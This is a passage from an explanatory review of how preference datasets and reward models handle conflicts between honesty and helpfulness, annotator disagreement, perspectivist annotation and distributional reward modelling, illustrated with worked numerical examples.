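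Rhodes (2026), *Not Self-Decidable*, found a similar result in a different task, sorting rules into those that software can check and those that need judgement. A far more detailed rubric with worked examples made language models agree more often but didn't make them more accurate.

Rewording the rubric has little effect on a judge that makes little use of it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used a model to reverse the meaning of HealthBench criteria, leaving the conversation and response unchanged. A judge that applied the criterion should usually have reversed its verdict, but their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, did so for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. When they kept the criterion and replaced a response that met it with one that didn't, the verdict changed in 37.7% of cases.

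These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A response that doesn't mention dosage fails both a criterion that requires the correct dose and the reversed one that requires an incorrect dose, so the verdict shouldn't always flip. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, with only a manual spot check, and the judge is small and old by current standards. But newer judges can also make mistakes on negatively worded criteria. Han and Kim describe a criterion that a response meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had asked and so failed, then marked the criterion as met.

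A judge who ignores the difference between two criteria hides conflicts between them, as a halo effect does. A reversal test on honesty and helpfulness would therefore be a useful check on any dataset with a very low conflict rate.

### Gaps in longer specifications

Developers also write much longer documents about how their models should behave, and language models that judge training data may work from them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for gaps and contradictions in OpenAI's document. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and collected answers from twelve models by four companies. In one request very close to the subject here, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing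 will definitely halve IT costs.

The researchers measured how far the models' answers diverged by scoring each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. They expected models from the same company to diverge most where the specification was unclear, since the company had trained them all to follow it. To test this, they had three language models check the answers of five OpenAI models against the specification and took the majority verdict. All five answers failed the check in 9.7% of the requests with the most divergence and in 0.7% of those with the least.

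Varying the answers should make it more likely that at least one is acceptable. If all five answers still fail, the specification may contain principles that no answer can satisfy together. The researchers found such contradictions when they read these cases. In other cases, very different answers all passed, which means the specification left the choice between them open.

Divergence is only a rough guide to such gaps, though. The five models differ in size and training, so they can diverge even where the specification is clear, and "fail" also covered answers whose compliance was judged ambiguous. The three checkers agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.42, and much of their disagreement came from reading the same principles differently. The same exercise would still help a rubric for preference data. Its writers could give several judges the cloud-computing request,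 see where they disagree, and have a person decide what the rubric should say about it.

### Removing a conflict or deciding it

Suppose a developer rewrites UltraFeedback's rubric so that "I don't know" gets a definite score for helpfulness, hedging counts against an answer only when the evidence doesn't justify it, and length doesn't matter. A detailed answer full of "probably" would then no longer lose to a short, plain one on honesty if its doubts were justified. The conflict between the two answers may disappear, because the old rubric scored a difference in tone as a difference in honesty.

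A rule for trading off honesty against helpfulness only determines which response wins. Careful judges would agree on the overall label, but the criterion scores and the conflict rate stay the same, and the model still learns to give up some of what the losing response offered.

Definitions can also lose information when they remove a conflict. On UltraFeedback's helpfulness scale, response A's score falls to 1 or 2 if its forecast is wrong. That score is right if a false promise makes the whole answer worthless to the user. But if the dose and schedule are still useful, the low score hides their value, and the data no longer show that the best response would combine A's instructions with B's account of the evidence. If the scale measured only practical detail, it would keep that information, but the data would show more conflicts.

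A lower conflict rate therefore doesn't show that a rubric is better. To measure how much of UltraFeedback's 18% comes from the wording, researchers would need to score the same few hundred pairs several times under each rubric, then show people the pairs where the conflict appeared or disappeared. The old rubric created the conflict if people accept the new scores as a fair description of the two responses, but the new rubric only hides it if they say the scores leave out something they care about.

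## When judges disagree, are they differing for good reasons?

Two careful people can prefer different responses even with a clear rubric and a trade-off rule. Researchers who examine the pairs that judges disagree on mostly find differences in length, format and the interpretation of the request, on which people can reasonably differ. But few of these pairs concern honesty, and the usual methods don't show whether a label reflects a considered preference or a mistake. Asking judges to explain their labels and review them later works better. In one such study, on a simpler task than judging chatbot answers, annotators withdrew enough labels to remove about a third of the variation.

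### What divides judges

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing a response or calling a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and a wider gap as a significant one. They also included the high-disagreement pairs that the original release left out.

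A pair counted as diverging if its annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this standard, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

These rates alone don't show that people want different things. If every pair had a right answer and each judge missed it 10% of the time at random, four judges would split on 34% of pairs and three judges on 27%. Better evidence of real differences is that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other, which mistakes on close calls wouldn't easily produce.

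The researchers developed ten categories of causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
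| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

*The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.*

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. In one pair of responses, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. In another pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes what such a server does, and the other displays a command prompt.

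The coding supports only the weaker conclusion that most disagreements have a reasonable possible explanation, which may not be the true one. None of the ten categories covers annotator mistakes. The "errors" row refers to faults in the responses, such as invented facts, which annotators may miss or take more or less seriously. If someone had clicked the wrong button for the necklace pair, the coders would still have seen a long answer and a short one, and could have attributed the disagreement to length. They also coded only diverging pairs, so we don't know whether differences in length are any rarer where annotators agree.

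The table covers little about honesty. Only the errors row is clearly about truth, and no category covers overconfidence or admitting uncertainty. Disagreements in the errors row are also less likely to be legitimate. If one judge notices an invented fact and another doesn't, the second has made a mistake. So judges' honesty scores may differ because of mistakes, even if people have good reasons to disagree about which response is better overall. If the percentages describe the 50 coded pairs, MultiPref's 14% is also only seven pairs.

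### Reward models for divided judges

Developers might want to know where judges disagree even if they don't know why. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't show this. The models predicted similar reward gaps for divisive pairs and for pairs on which people agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

A single reward per response cannot represent disagreement among judges well. The best-fitting gap between the rewards for two responses, A and B, is zero if every judge thinks they are equally good, but it is also zero if half the judges strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

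Their alternative gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The gap between responses A and B then has mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ is higher when more annotators call the pair a tie. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 stands for a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 for a slight preference, and anything larger for a significant one. Training adjusts the distributions so that the probability of each label matches the share of annotators who gave it.

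Suppose the mean gap is zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of judges will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split equally between A and B. A standard reward model would predict a 50% chance of preferring A in both cases.

A second version, for HelpSteer2, predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

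The researchers tested how well each model distinguished significantly divisive pairs from agreed ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the standard models, they treated a smaller reward gap as a sign of division.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
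|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

*Accuracy is how often the model predicts an annotator's choice.*

On each dataset, the better distributional model beat the better Bradley–Terry model by 0.16, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a score of 0.65 means the distributional model still ranks the wrong pair as more divisive about a third of the time.

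A wide distribution of ratings doesn't show why the judges disagreed, since random mistakes on a hard question can produce one just as two opposing tastes can. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each possible rating, so it can represent two camps of judges as two separate peaks. Its training pairs record which response won and, in some versions, whether a response was good, normal or bad. But its main results measure accuracy, not whether the peaks correspond to real groups of people.

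A language-model judge given a widely used prompt picked a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed (73.8%) as in pairs where they agreed on a winner (73.1%). When requests were ambiguous, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user what they meant. Both approaches are reasonable, so a model that admits it doesn't understand a request may lose points for a choice on which people differ.

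### Different scores or different weights?

Two people can prefer different responses because they score the criteria differently, or because they agree on the scores but weight the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues looked for differences in the scores using MultiPref, whose annotators compared responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. The researchers used each annotator's judgements on the three criteria to predict their overall choice, but only where one response dominated the other.

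In 2,707 cases where the rater had an overall preference, the rule picked a winner from that rater's own scores and also from the average of the other three raters' scores. The rater's own scores contradicted their overall choice in 16 cases (0.6%), and the other raters' scores contradicted it in 780 (28.8%). The gap was similar when the researchers used one other rater's scores instead of the average, on 2,175 cases (0.55% and 29.9%), so averaging wasn't responsible for it.

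The rule and the overall choices stayed the same, so the increase must come from the criterion scores. People disagree about which response is more helpful or more truthful before they weigh one quality against the other. They may understand the criteria differently. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean detailed and another may take it to mean easy to follow.

But the raters could also be making mistakes. Suppose each rater forms a single impression of which response is better, gets it wrong 18% of the time, and scores every criterion to match that impression. A rater's own scores would never contradict their overall choice, but another rater's scores would contradict it about 30% of the time. A strong halo effect combined with random error would produce results much like the actual ones.

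The comparison also doesn't show how people weigh honesty against helpfulness, because the dominance rule makes no prediction when criteria conflict. If someone finds A more helpful and B more truthful, the comparison excludes that case. Such cases seem uncommon by the raters' own scores. Among 3,515 cases in which the rater had an overall preference, one response was dominant by those scores in 3,269, so the criteria conflicted in at most 7%. A halo effect would also lower that figure.

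### Why some studies find mostly mistakes

*RLTHF* (2025) treats many disputed labels as errors. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels, reversed the labels that didn't match its predictions, and used the result as the correct answers in their experiments. They reversed 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Training with these labels reversed raised a model's win rate against its starting point from 51.0% to 55.7% on Anthropic HH, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. But a reward model mostly learns the majority's preferences, so this procedure can reverse a minority's sincere choices along with the mistakes. Yeh and Li give another reason for doubt, since they found that reversing rejected labels made results worse on three of four datasets.

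Much of the difference between studies comes from how they select pairs. Yeh, Tao and colleagues found that clear mistakes made up most of the pairs where every reward model rejected the label, but only 2% of those where new annotators often disagreed with each other. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the 2% figure in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* to argue that most such disagreement comes from subjectivity and differing standards.

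Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of responses. In 800, one response is clearly better, and each judge picks the worse one 5% of the time. The other 200 are matters of taste on which people are evenly split. If four judges label every pair, they will disagree on about 148 clear pairs and 175 matters of taste, so mistakes cause 46% of the disagreements. Now suppose the same judges give each pair only one label, and a researcher examines the labels that every reward model disagrees with. If the models pick the better response in clear pairs and are split on matters of taste, they will all disagree with about 40 labels on clear pairs and few others, so almost every label the researcher examines will be a mistake.

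The studies also had different aims. Yeh, Tao and colleagues asked what made a label unreliable and had a category for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, who asked why judges differed, had no such category.

Judges probably disagree partly because of mistakes and partly because their tastes differ. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared the original human labels in a verified dataset with new labels that people and language models had produced together. The two sets matched on 87% of objective pairs and 77% of subjective ones. If all the mismatches on objective pairs were errors, and errors were equally common on subjective pairs, errors would explain 13 of the 23 percentage points of mismatch on subjective pairs, and taste would explain the other 10. This estimate is crude because subjective pairs may also be harder to judge.

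### What the options allow judges to say

Judges can only disagree about differences that the responses contain. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but a dataset can't record this difference in preference if every response is secular.

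The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday requests. Some responses were written to reflect traditional or secular values, and others to emphasise security or self-expression. Within every country, people differed widely on both dimensions. Almost all the answers that 21 language models gave in English were secular and favoured self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

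Some of the spread among people may be noise. Each person saw 20 requests, only about seven of them on any one dimension, so people who chose at random would also have had a range of scores. Comparing the two halves of each person's answers would show how much of the difference is stable. The lack of variety among the models is harder to dismiss as noise. When the researchers drew four answers to the same request from one model, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a traditional response. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised this to 60%.

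If the models express similar values, much of what judges can still disagree about is style. This may help explain why length and format are so prominent in the coding of MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

The Community Alignment dataset, which the same researchers built using this more varied sampling, contains 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it easier to distinguish real disagreement from a few mistakes. If ten judges all preferred the same response but each had a 10% chance of picking the other by mistake, they would split 6–4 or more evenly only about 1% of the time. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

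Forcing judges to pick one winner can create disagreement between people who find both responses acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed this constraint in *Hidden Consensus* by asking 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, and to give a reason. The prompts dealt with subjects such as religion, language and work, and three people judged the responses to each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support.

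That figure is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, at least two responses would have won majority support for about 80% of prompts. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that they chose deliberately. For instance, some accepted a response about office solidarity with Gaza because it balanced moral principle with career obligations, although another response had more support.

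The same paper gives an example about truth. If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, one judge may favour "1957", when Malaya gained independence, and another "1963", when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Both answers have a historical basis, so judges can disagree about truthfulness without either having the facts wrong. A response that gave both dates and explained the difference could satisfy both judges.

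### Asking judges to check their own labels

Written reasons are more useful if the judges see them again. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tested this on natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators gave each of 500 items one or more labels and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons for each item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

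The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotators who gave it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it. If they still accepted at least one reason, the label counted as valid, even if other annotators had chosen differently.

Annotators compared the statement that a newspaper insert could cost as much as $5 with a passage in which its price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents". One annotator labelled the statement a contradiction because the passage mentioned cents, not $5, but on review rejected that reason because the passage gave no maximum price. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reason, so whether the label counts as an error depends on who decides.

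| Labels remaining | Agreement among annotators | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those the annotator still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those most of the other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

*Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha.*

If everyone had agreed, there would have been one label per item. About a third of the excess was error by the annotators' own later judgement, and more than 60% was error by their peers' judgement. But removing labels that other people reject is bound to raise agreement, and it may also remove legitimate minority views. These shares probably don't apply to preference data, because the researchers chose items that had divided earlier annotators, and the task has clearer rules than judging helpfulness.

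Having annotators review their own judgments is fairer to minorities, but some may give up a good reason after reading several opposing ones, and others may defend a bad one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) therefore uses both rounds of the same data to estimate each item's difficulty separately from stable differences between annotators.

Another test is whether a judge's past labels predict their future ones, as they should if the labels reflect stable tastes rather than random slips. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, tried this on a task where people decide how two neighbouring sentences are related, such as by cause or contrast. With five broad categories, a model that learned each person's habits predicted their labels with 84% accuracy, compared with 44% for a model that assumed one correct answer. With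 17 finer categories, the figures fell to 44% and 28%. The researchers attribute much of the inconsistency to mentally demanding cases rather than differences in viewpoint. Deciding whether a response overstates its evidence is also demanding, so judges may disagree about honesty simply because it is hard to assess.

But a judge who is easy to predict isn't necessarily right, since they may simply always trust a confident tone. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect a judge who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Judges' written reasons can reveal both habits.

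Researchers could ask each judge to label honesty and helpfulness separately and give a reason for each label, then show the judges everyone's reasons anonymously a month later. In the magnesium example, two judges might both have labeled B more honest, one "because it sounds careful" and the other "because the trials conflict and A doesn't mention it". If the first judge withdraws the label, the conflict it created was an error. If two judges disagree about which response is more helpful, and neither changes their mind after understanding the other's reasons, they probably want different things. *VariErr*'s annotators each spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes per item in total, so reviewing 300 pairs at that rate would take about 100 hours.

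Reviewing the judges' reasons won't correct a false belief they all share. If they all wrongly think the trials support A's forecast, they will accept "A is more honest because it is accurate and clear" in both rounds. At least one reviewer needs to have read the trials.

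## Should the disagreement stay in the data?

Perspectivists think the disagreement should stay in the data because differing labels can each be valid. Their case is convincing for judgements about how to weigh honesty against helpfulness, less so for judgements about whether a response helped, and weak for judgements about whether a claim is true. Developers should still publish every judge's labels in all three cases, because nobody can separate mistakes from minority views using only the merged label. Training on the unmerged labels is harder to justify. It can lower a model's confidence on divisive items, but the model may learn the judges' mistakes as if they were opinions, and it tends to be least accurate at predicting the labels of unusual judges.

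### How perspectivism developed

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, challenged the assumption that every item has one correct label. They asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence said that gadolinium agents given to patients with kidney failure "show signs of" a particular disease. Some workers chose "cause" and others chose "side effect", and both readings seem reasonable. So Aroyo and Welty record how many workers chose each relation, and treat a wide spread as a sign that the sentence is vague. In their experiments, the spread stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence.

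Aroyo and Welty also claim that, outside mathematics, "truth is entirely relative". Their examples don't support that, because the workers disagreed about what a sentence expressed, not about what the drug does. Another sentence stated only that a physician had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked a causal relation because they knew there was one, while crowdworkers, who read more literally, marked none. Aroyo and Welty's own method also classes workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with anyone else.

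Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) introduced the name "data perspectivism" in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* and described a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivists collect many labels for each item and then merge them, while strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training and evaluation, for example by including an item once for every label it received. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) classifies the Dawid–Skene model as weak perspectivism, which fits this definition. According to the same paper, strong perspectivists can still accept that factual tasks have correct answers.

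Basile and colleagues apply their proposal to medicine as well as to matters of taste, since specialists often disagree. In one study of ovarian cancer slides, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25. But the slides may just be difficult to grade, and for such cases Basile and colleagues suggest the weak form, which gives more weight to the most reliable raters.

In 2022, Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" can imply that somebody is wrong. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) extend the argument to preference data in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (German for "end in itself"). They argue that developers should preserve variation because it reflects people's differing values, not only because it might improve a model. They want datasets to include each annotator's labels, to draw annotators from the population the model will serve, and to collect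 ratings and written comments as well as choices between two responses.

They don't want to preserve slips and misunderstandings. They cite Zhang and colleagues' study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to put pure annotation error at under 25% of disagreements. That appears to be a misreading, because the study's error category covers faults in the responses, not annotators' mistakes.

### Is more than one answer valid?

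The argument for keeping disagreement through training depends on four claims: more than one answer is valid, the labels record those answers, merging the labels loses them, and that loss makes the model worse. The strength of the first claim depends on what the judge was deciding.

The argument for keeping disagreement in the data mostly fails when judges disagree about whether a claim is true. Magnesium either halves a typical patient's migraines or it doesn't, and a judge's misreading of the trials is an error rather than a valid perspective. If a fifth of judges believe a misconception, a model that reproduced their views would state it a fifth of the time. Some apparent exceptions come from unclear questions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer et al., 2026) separates ambiguous inputs, which lack information needed to interpret them, from "polyphonic" ones, whose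 meaning is clear but on which people hold different valid views. The question of when Malaysia became independent is ambiguous, so a model should explain both dates instead of learning what share of people prefer each.

Honesty involves more than truth, so some disagreement about it is reasonable. Two people can read the same mixed trials and reach somewhat different levels of confidence. Xu, Santosh and Plank give an example from MultiPref that shows how hard these cases are to classify. A user asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One response says no, and the other says the question remains open. Two annotators prefer different responses, which the paper presents as legitimate variation in preferences about content. But if the question is open, the flat "no" overstates what anyone knows. An annotator may legitimately like its directness, but shouldn't rate it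 more honest for that reason.

Whether a response helped depends on whom it was supposed to help. Judges know best what they themselves would find useful, so two judges who prefer different responses can both be right if each is speaking for themselves or for users like them. They don't have the same authority on what would help a stranger with migraines, and if "helpful" means improving that stranger's decision, one judge can be wrong. Many datasets don't record which kind of judgment the judges were asked to make.

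The first step is most plausible when judges disagree about how to weigh honesty against helpfulness. Suppose two judges agree that response A has the more useful dosing schedule and that response B describes the evidence more accurately. If one prefers A and the other prefers B, no trial result would show that either is mistaken. A developer may still refuse to train a model to deceive people, however many would accept it. Preference datasets contain little direct evidence about weighing, because an overall preference depends on both how a judge scores the responses on each quality and how they weigh those scores. In MultiPref, people often disagreed about the scores themselves.

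### Do the labels express those answers?

Even when several answers are valid, a label may not express any of them. The repeated ratings in PRISM showed that people often give a score without having an opinion. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on modelling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that annotators were inconsistent with themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. They warn that disagreement in existing datasets may combine real differences in perspective with confusion and fatigue.

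Errors that stay in the data can therefore look like perspectives. Suppose everyone who reads the magnesium pair carefully finds B more honest, but 20% of judges guess. Half of the guesses go to A, so 10% of the labels favour A. A model trained to match the labels will then learn a minority view that no judge holds.

Perspectivists can reply that some disagreements don't look like guessing. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that had persuaded them. In 43% of the disputed posts they tested, all three workers chose either "hateful" or "offensive" and differed only over which. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words marked by either worker were marked by both. Workers who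 disagreed because they misread posts should often have marked different words, so this overlap fits people who noticed the same things but applied different standards. But a careless worker could also mark an obvious slur and then click the wrong label, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three labels per post can't rule out noise.

A second reply is that merging the labels doesn't solve the problem either, because a majority vote discards the correct labels when most judges share a mistake. If researchers keep the individual labels, they can at least look for the mistake later by asking judges to review their reasons or by checking the minority's claims. Xu, Santosh and Plank concede that written reasons help separate errors from variation but don't fully settle which is which. Doubts about the labels are therefore a good reason not to train on all of them as they stand, but not a reason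 to delete any.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether a disagreement counts as a fault also depends on what researchers asked the judges to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive annotation, judges give their own views, and the dataset works like a survey of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, judges apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to choose one approach deliberately and document the choice. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as a use for prescriptive annotation.

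Preference datasets often combine descriptive and prescriptive annotation by accident. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers use their own idea of helpfulness, which is descriptive, and then trained a reward model as though everyone had applied the same standard. UltraFeedback's scales are prescriptive, but GPT-4 chose the weights for the overall score.

A dataset about honesty and helpfulness could use different instructions for each judgement:

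| Judgement | Instructions | What a disagreement may mean | What to train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Prescriptive: check it against stated evidence | A judge made a mistake, or the claim is ambiguous | One label, with a level of confidence |
| Did the response help? | Descriptive, from people who have the problem | Users' needs differ, or a judge misjudged their own | Separate labels for different kinds of user |
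| Which matters more here? | Descriptive, to find out what people want | People have different priorities | A written trade-off rule informed by the answers |

Prescriptive instructions can also produce false agreement. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because the guidelines forced annotators to make choices they might not believe in. Han and Kim got a similar result when they rewrote ambiguous rubric clauses. A prescriptive honesty rubric therefore needs testing against outside evidence.

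### What merging loses

If a dataset gives only the majority's verdict on each criterion, readers can't tell how many judges saw a conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 judges find A more helpful and 60 find B more honest, so the merged labels show a conflict. If the same 60 people make up both majorities, the other 40 prefer B for helpfulness and A for honesty, and every judge sees a conflict. If the two majorities overlap as little as possible, only 20 judges see one. The percentages for each criterion are the same in both cases, so researchers also need to know which honesty and helpfulness labels came from the same person.

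Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when its input omits something that influenced the labels. This hidden context, as they call it, could be the judge's identity, or whether the judge was comparing responses on honesty or on helpfulness. They proved that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average share of the vote against every response in the set, counting the comparison with itself as 50%.

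The main idea of the proof is short. Let $\hat u(a)$ be the reward the model learns for response $a$, and let $p(a,c)$ be the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $c$. At the best fit, the model's predicted wins for each response must add up to its actual wins, because otherwise raising or lowering its reward would fit the votes better:

$$\sum_c \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_c p(a,c)$$

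The left side increases with $\hat u(a)$, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher reward. Dividing its wins by the number of responses gives its Borda count.

The researchers' numerical example also works for the magnesium question. Add a response D that only tells the user to see a doctor, and suppose that 100 people would value the three responses as follows:

| Group | A: confident, with a dose | B: cautious | D: "see a doctor" |
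|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 people | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A beats both B and D by 60 votes to 40 and has the highest average value (6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for D). But B beats D by 90 to 10, which raises B's Borda count to 0.60, above A's 0.57. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives B a reward about 0.15 higher than A's, so it predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A. If D weren't in the dataset, the model would rank A first.

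A may not deserve to win, since the votes can't show whether its promise is true. But nobody chose the Borda count to settle the matter, and its result depends on which other responses happen to be in the data. It also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences, because A's 60 supporters could put A back in first place by pretending to prefer D to B.

The theorem assumes that judges compare every pair of responses equally often. With only two responses, the Borda count and the majority vote always pick the same winner. Real datasets have few responses per prompt, and the reward model has to generalise between prompts, so the theorem illustrates how merging can go wrong but doesn't exactly describe what a deployed reward model does.

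Keeping every vote wouldn't recover everything either, because a vote doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an answer. Suppose half of users gain 3 points from B instead of A and the other half lose 1. The vote is tied, but B is better on average. If half gain 1 and half lose 3, the vote is still tied, but B is worse on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. Their result supports Xu, Santosh and Plank's request for ratings as well as choices, although people may use a rating scale differently.

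### Predicting a range of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation, an approach Zhang and colleagues later used to handle disagreement among judges. The other predicts a probability for each of ten possible scores.

They tested both on the Anthropic HH data, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. At first, the models could predict the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness data tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. Its labels matched the human ones only 63% of the time when both used the same criterion.

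The distributions did reflect the mixture. With the mean-and-deviation model, the response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the labels were about helpfulness and 77% when all were about harmlessness, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The researchers then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers:

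| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model became safer when responses were ranked by the low end of their predicted distributions, the score that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. Predicting a distribution wasn't enough by itself, since the version that used the average did worse than the standard model. Suppose response A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A has the higher mean, but B ranks higher because its low-end score is about −0.7, compared with −3.7 for A.

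This is in effect a trade-off rule, because the strongest objection, whether from one group or on one criterion, becomes close to a veto. It would protect honesty if the judges who objected had spotted a false claim, but it would penalise an honest response if they had mistaken an unwelcome truth for a falsehood. The method can't separate these cases, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random mistakes as hidden context. They also point out that a developer who knows which criterion each label used could train two models and combine them explicitly. For honesty and helpfulness, recording the criterion is therefore simpler than trying to infer it afterwards.

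The mean-and-deviation model has another weakness. It could double every mean and every standard deviation without changing any predicted vote, so votes alone don't determine how wide the distributions are. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale by adding a coarse quality label to individual responses, such as bad, normal or good. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the cut-offs between these levels, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the normal scores that correspond to the shares of judgements above each. The standard deviation $s$ and mean $r$ are then

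$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the cut-offs are at 0 and 1, 84% of judges rate a response above "bad", and 50% rate it "good". The response's mean and standard deviation are then both 1. If only 69% rate it above "bad" and 50% still rate it "good", the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation doubles, because more judges rate it "bad".

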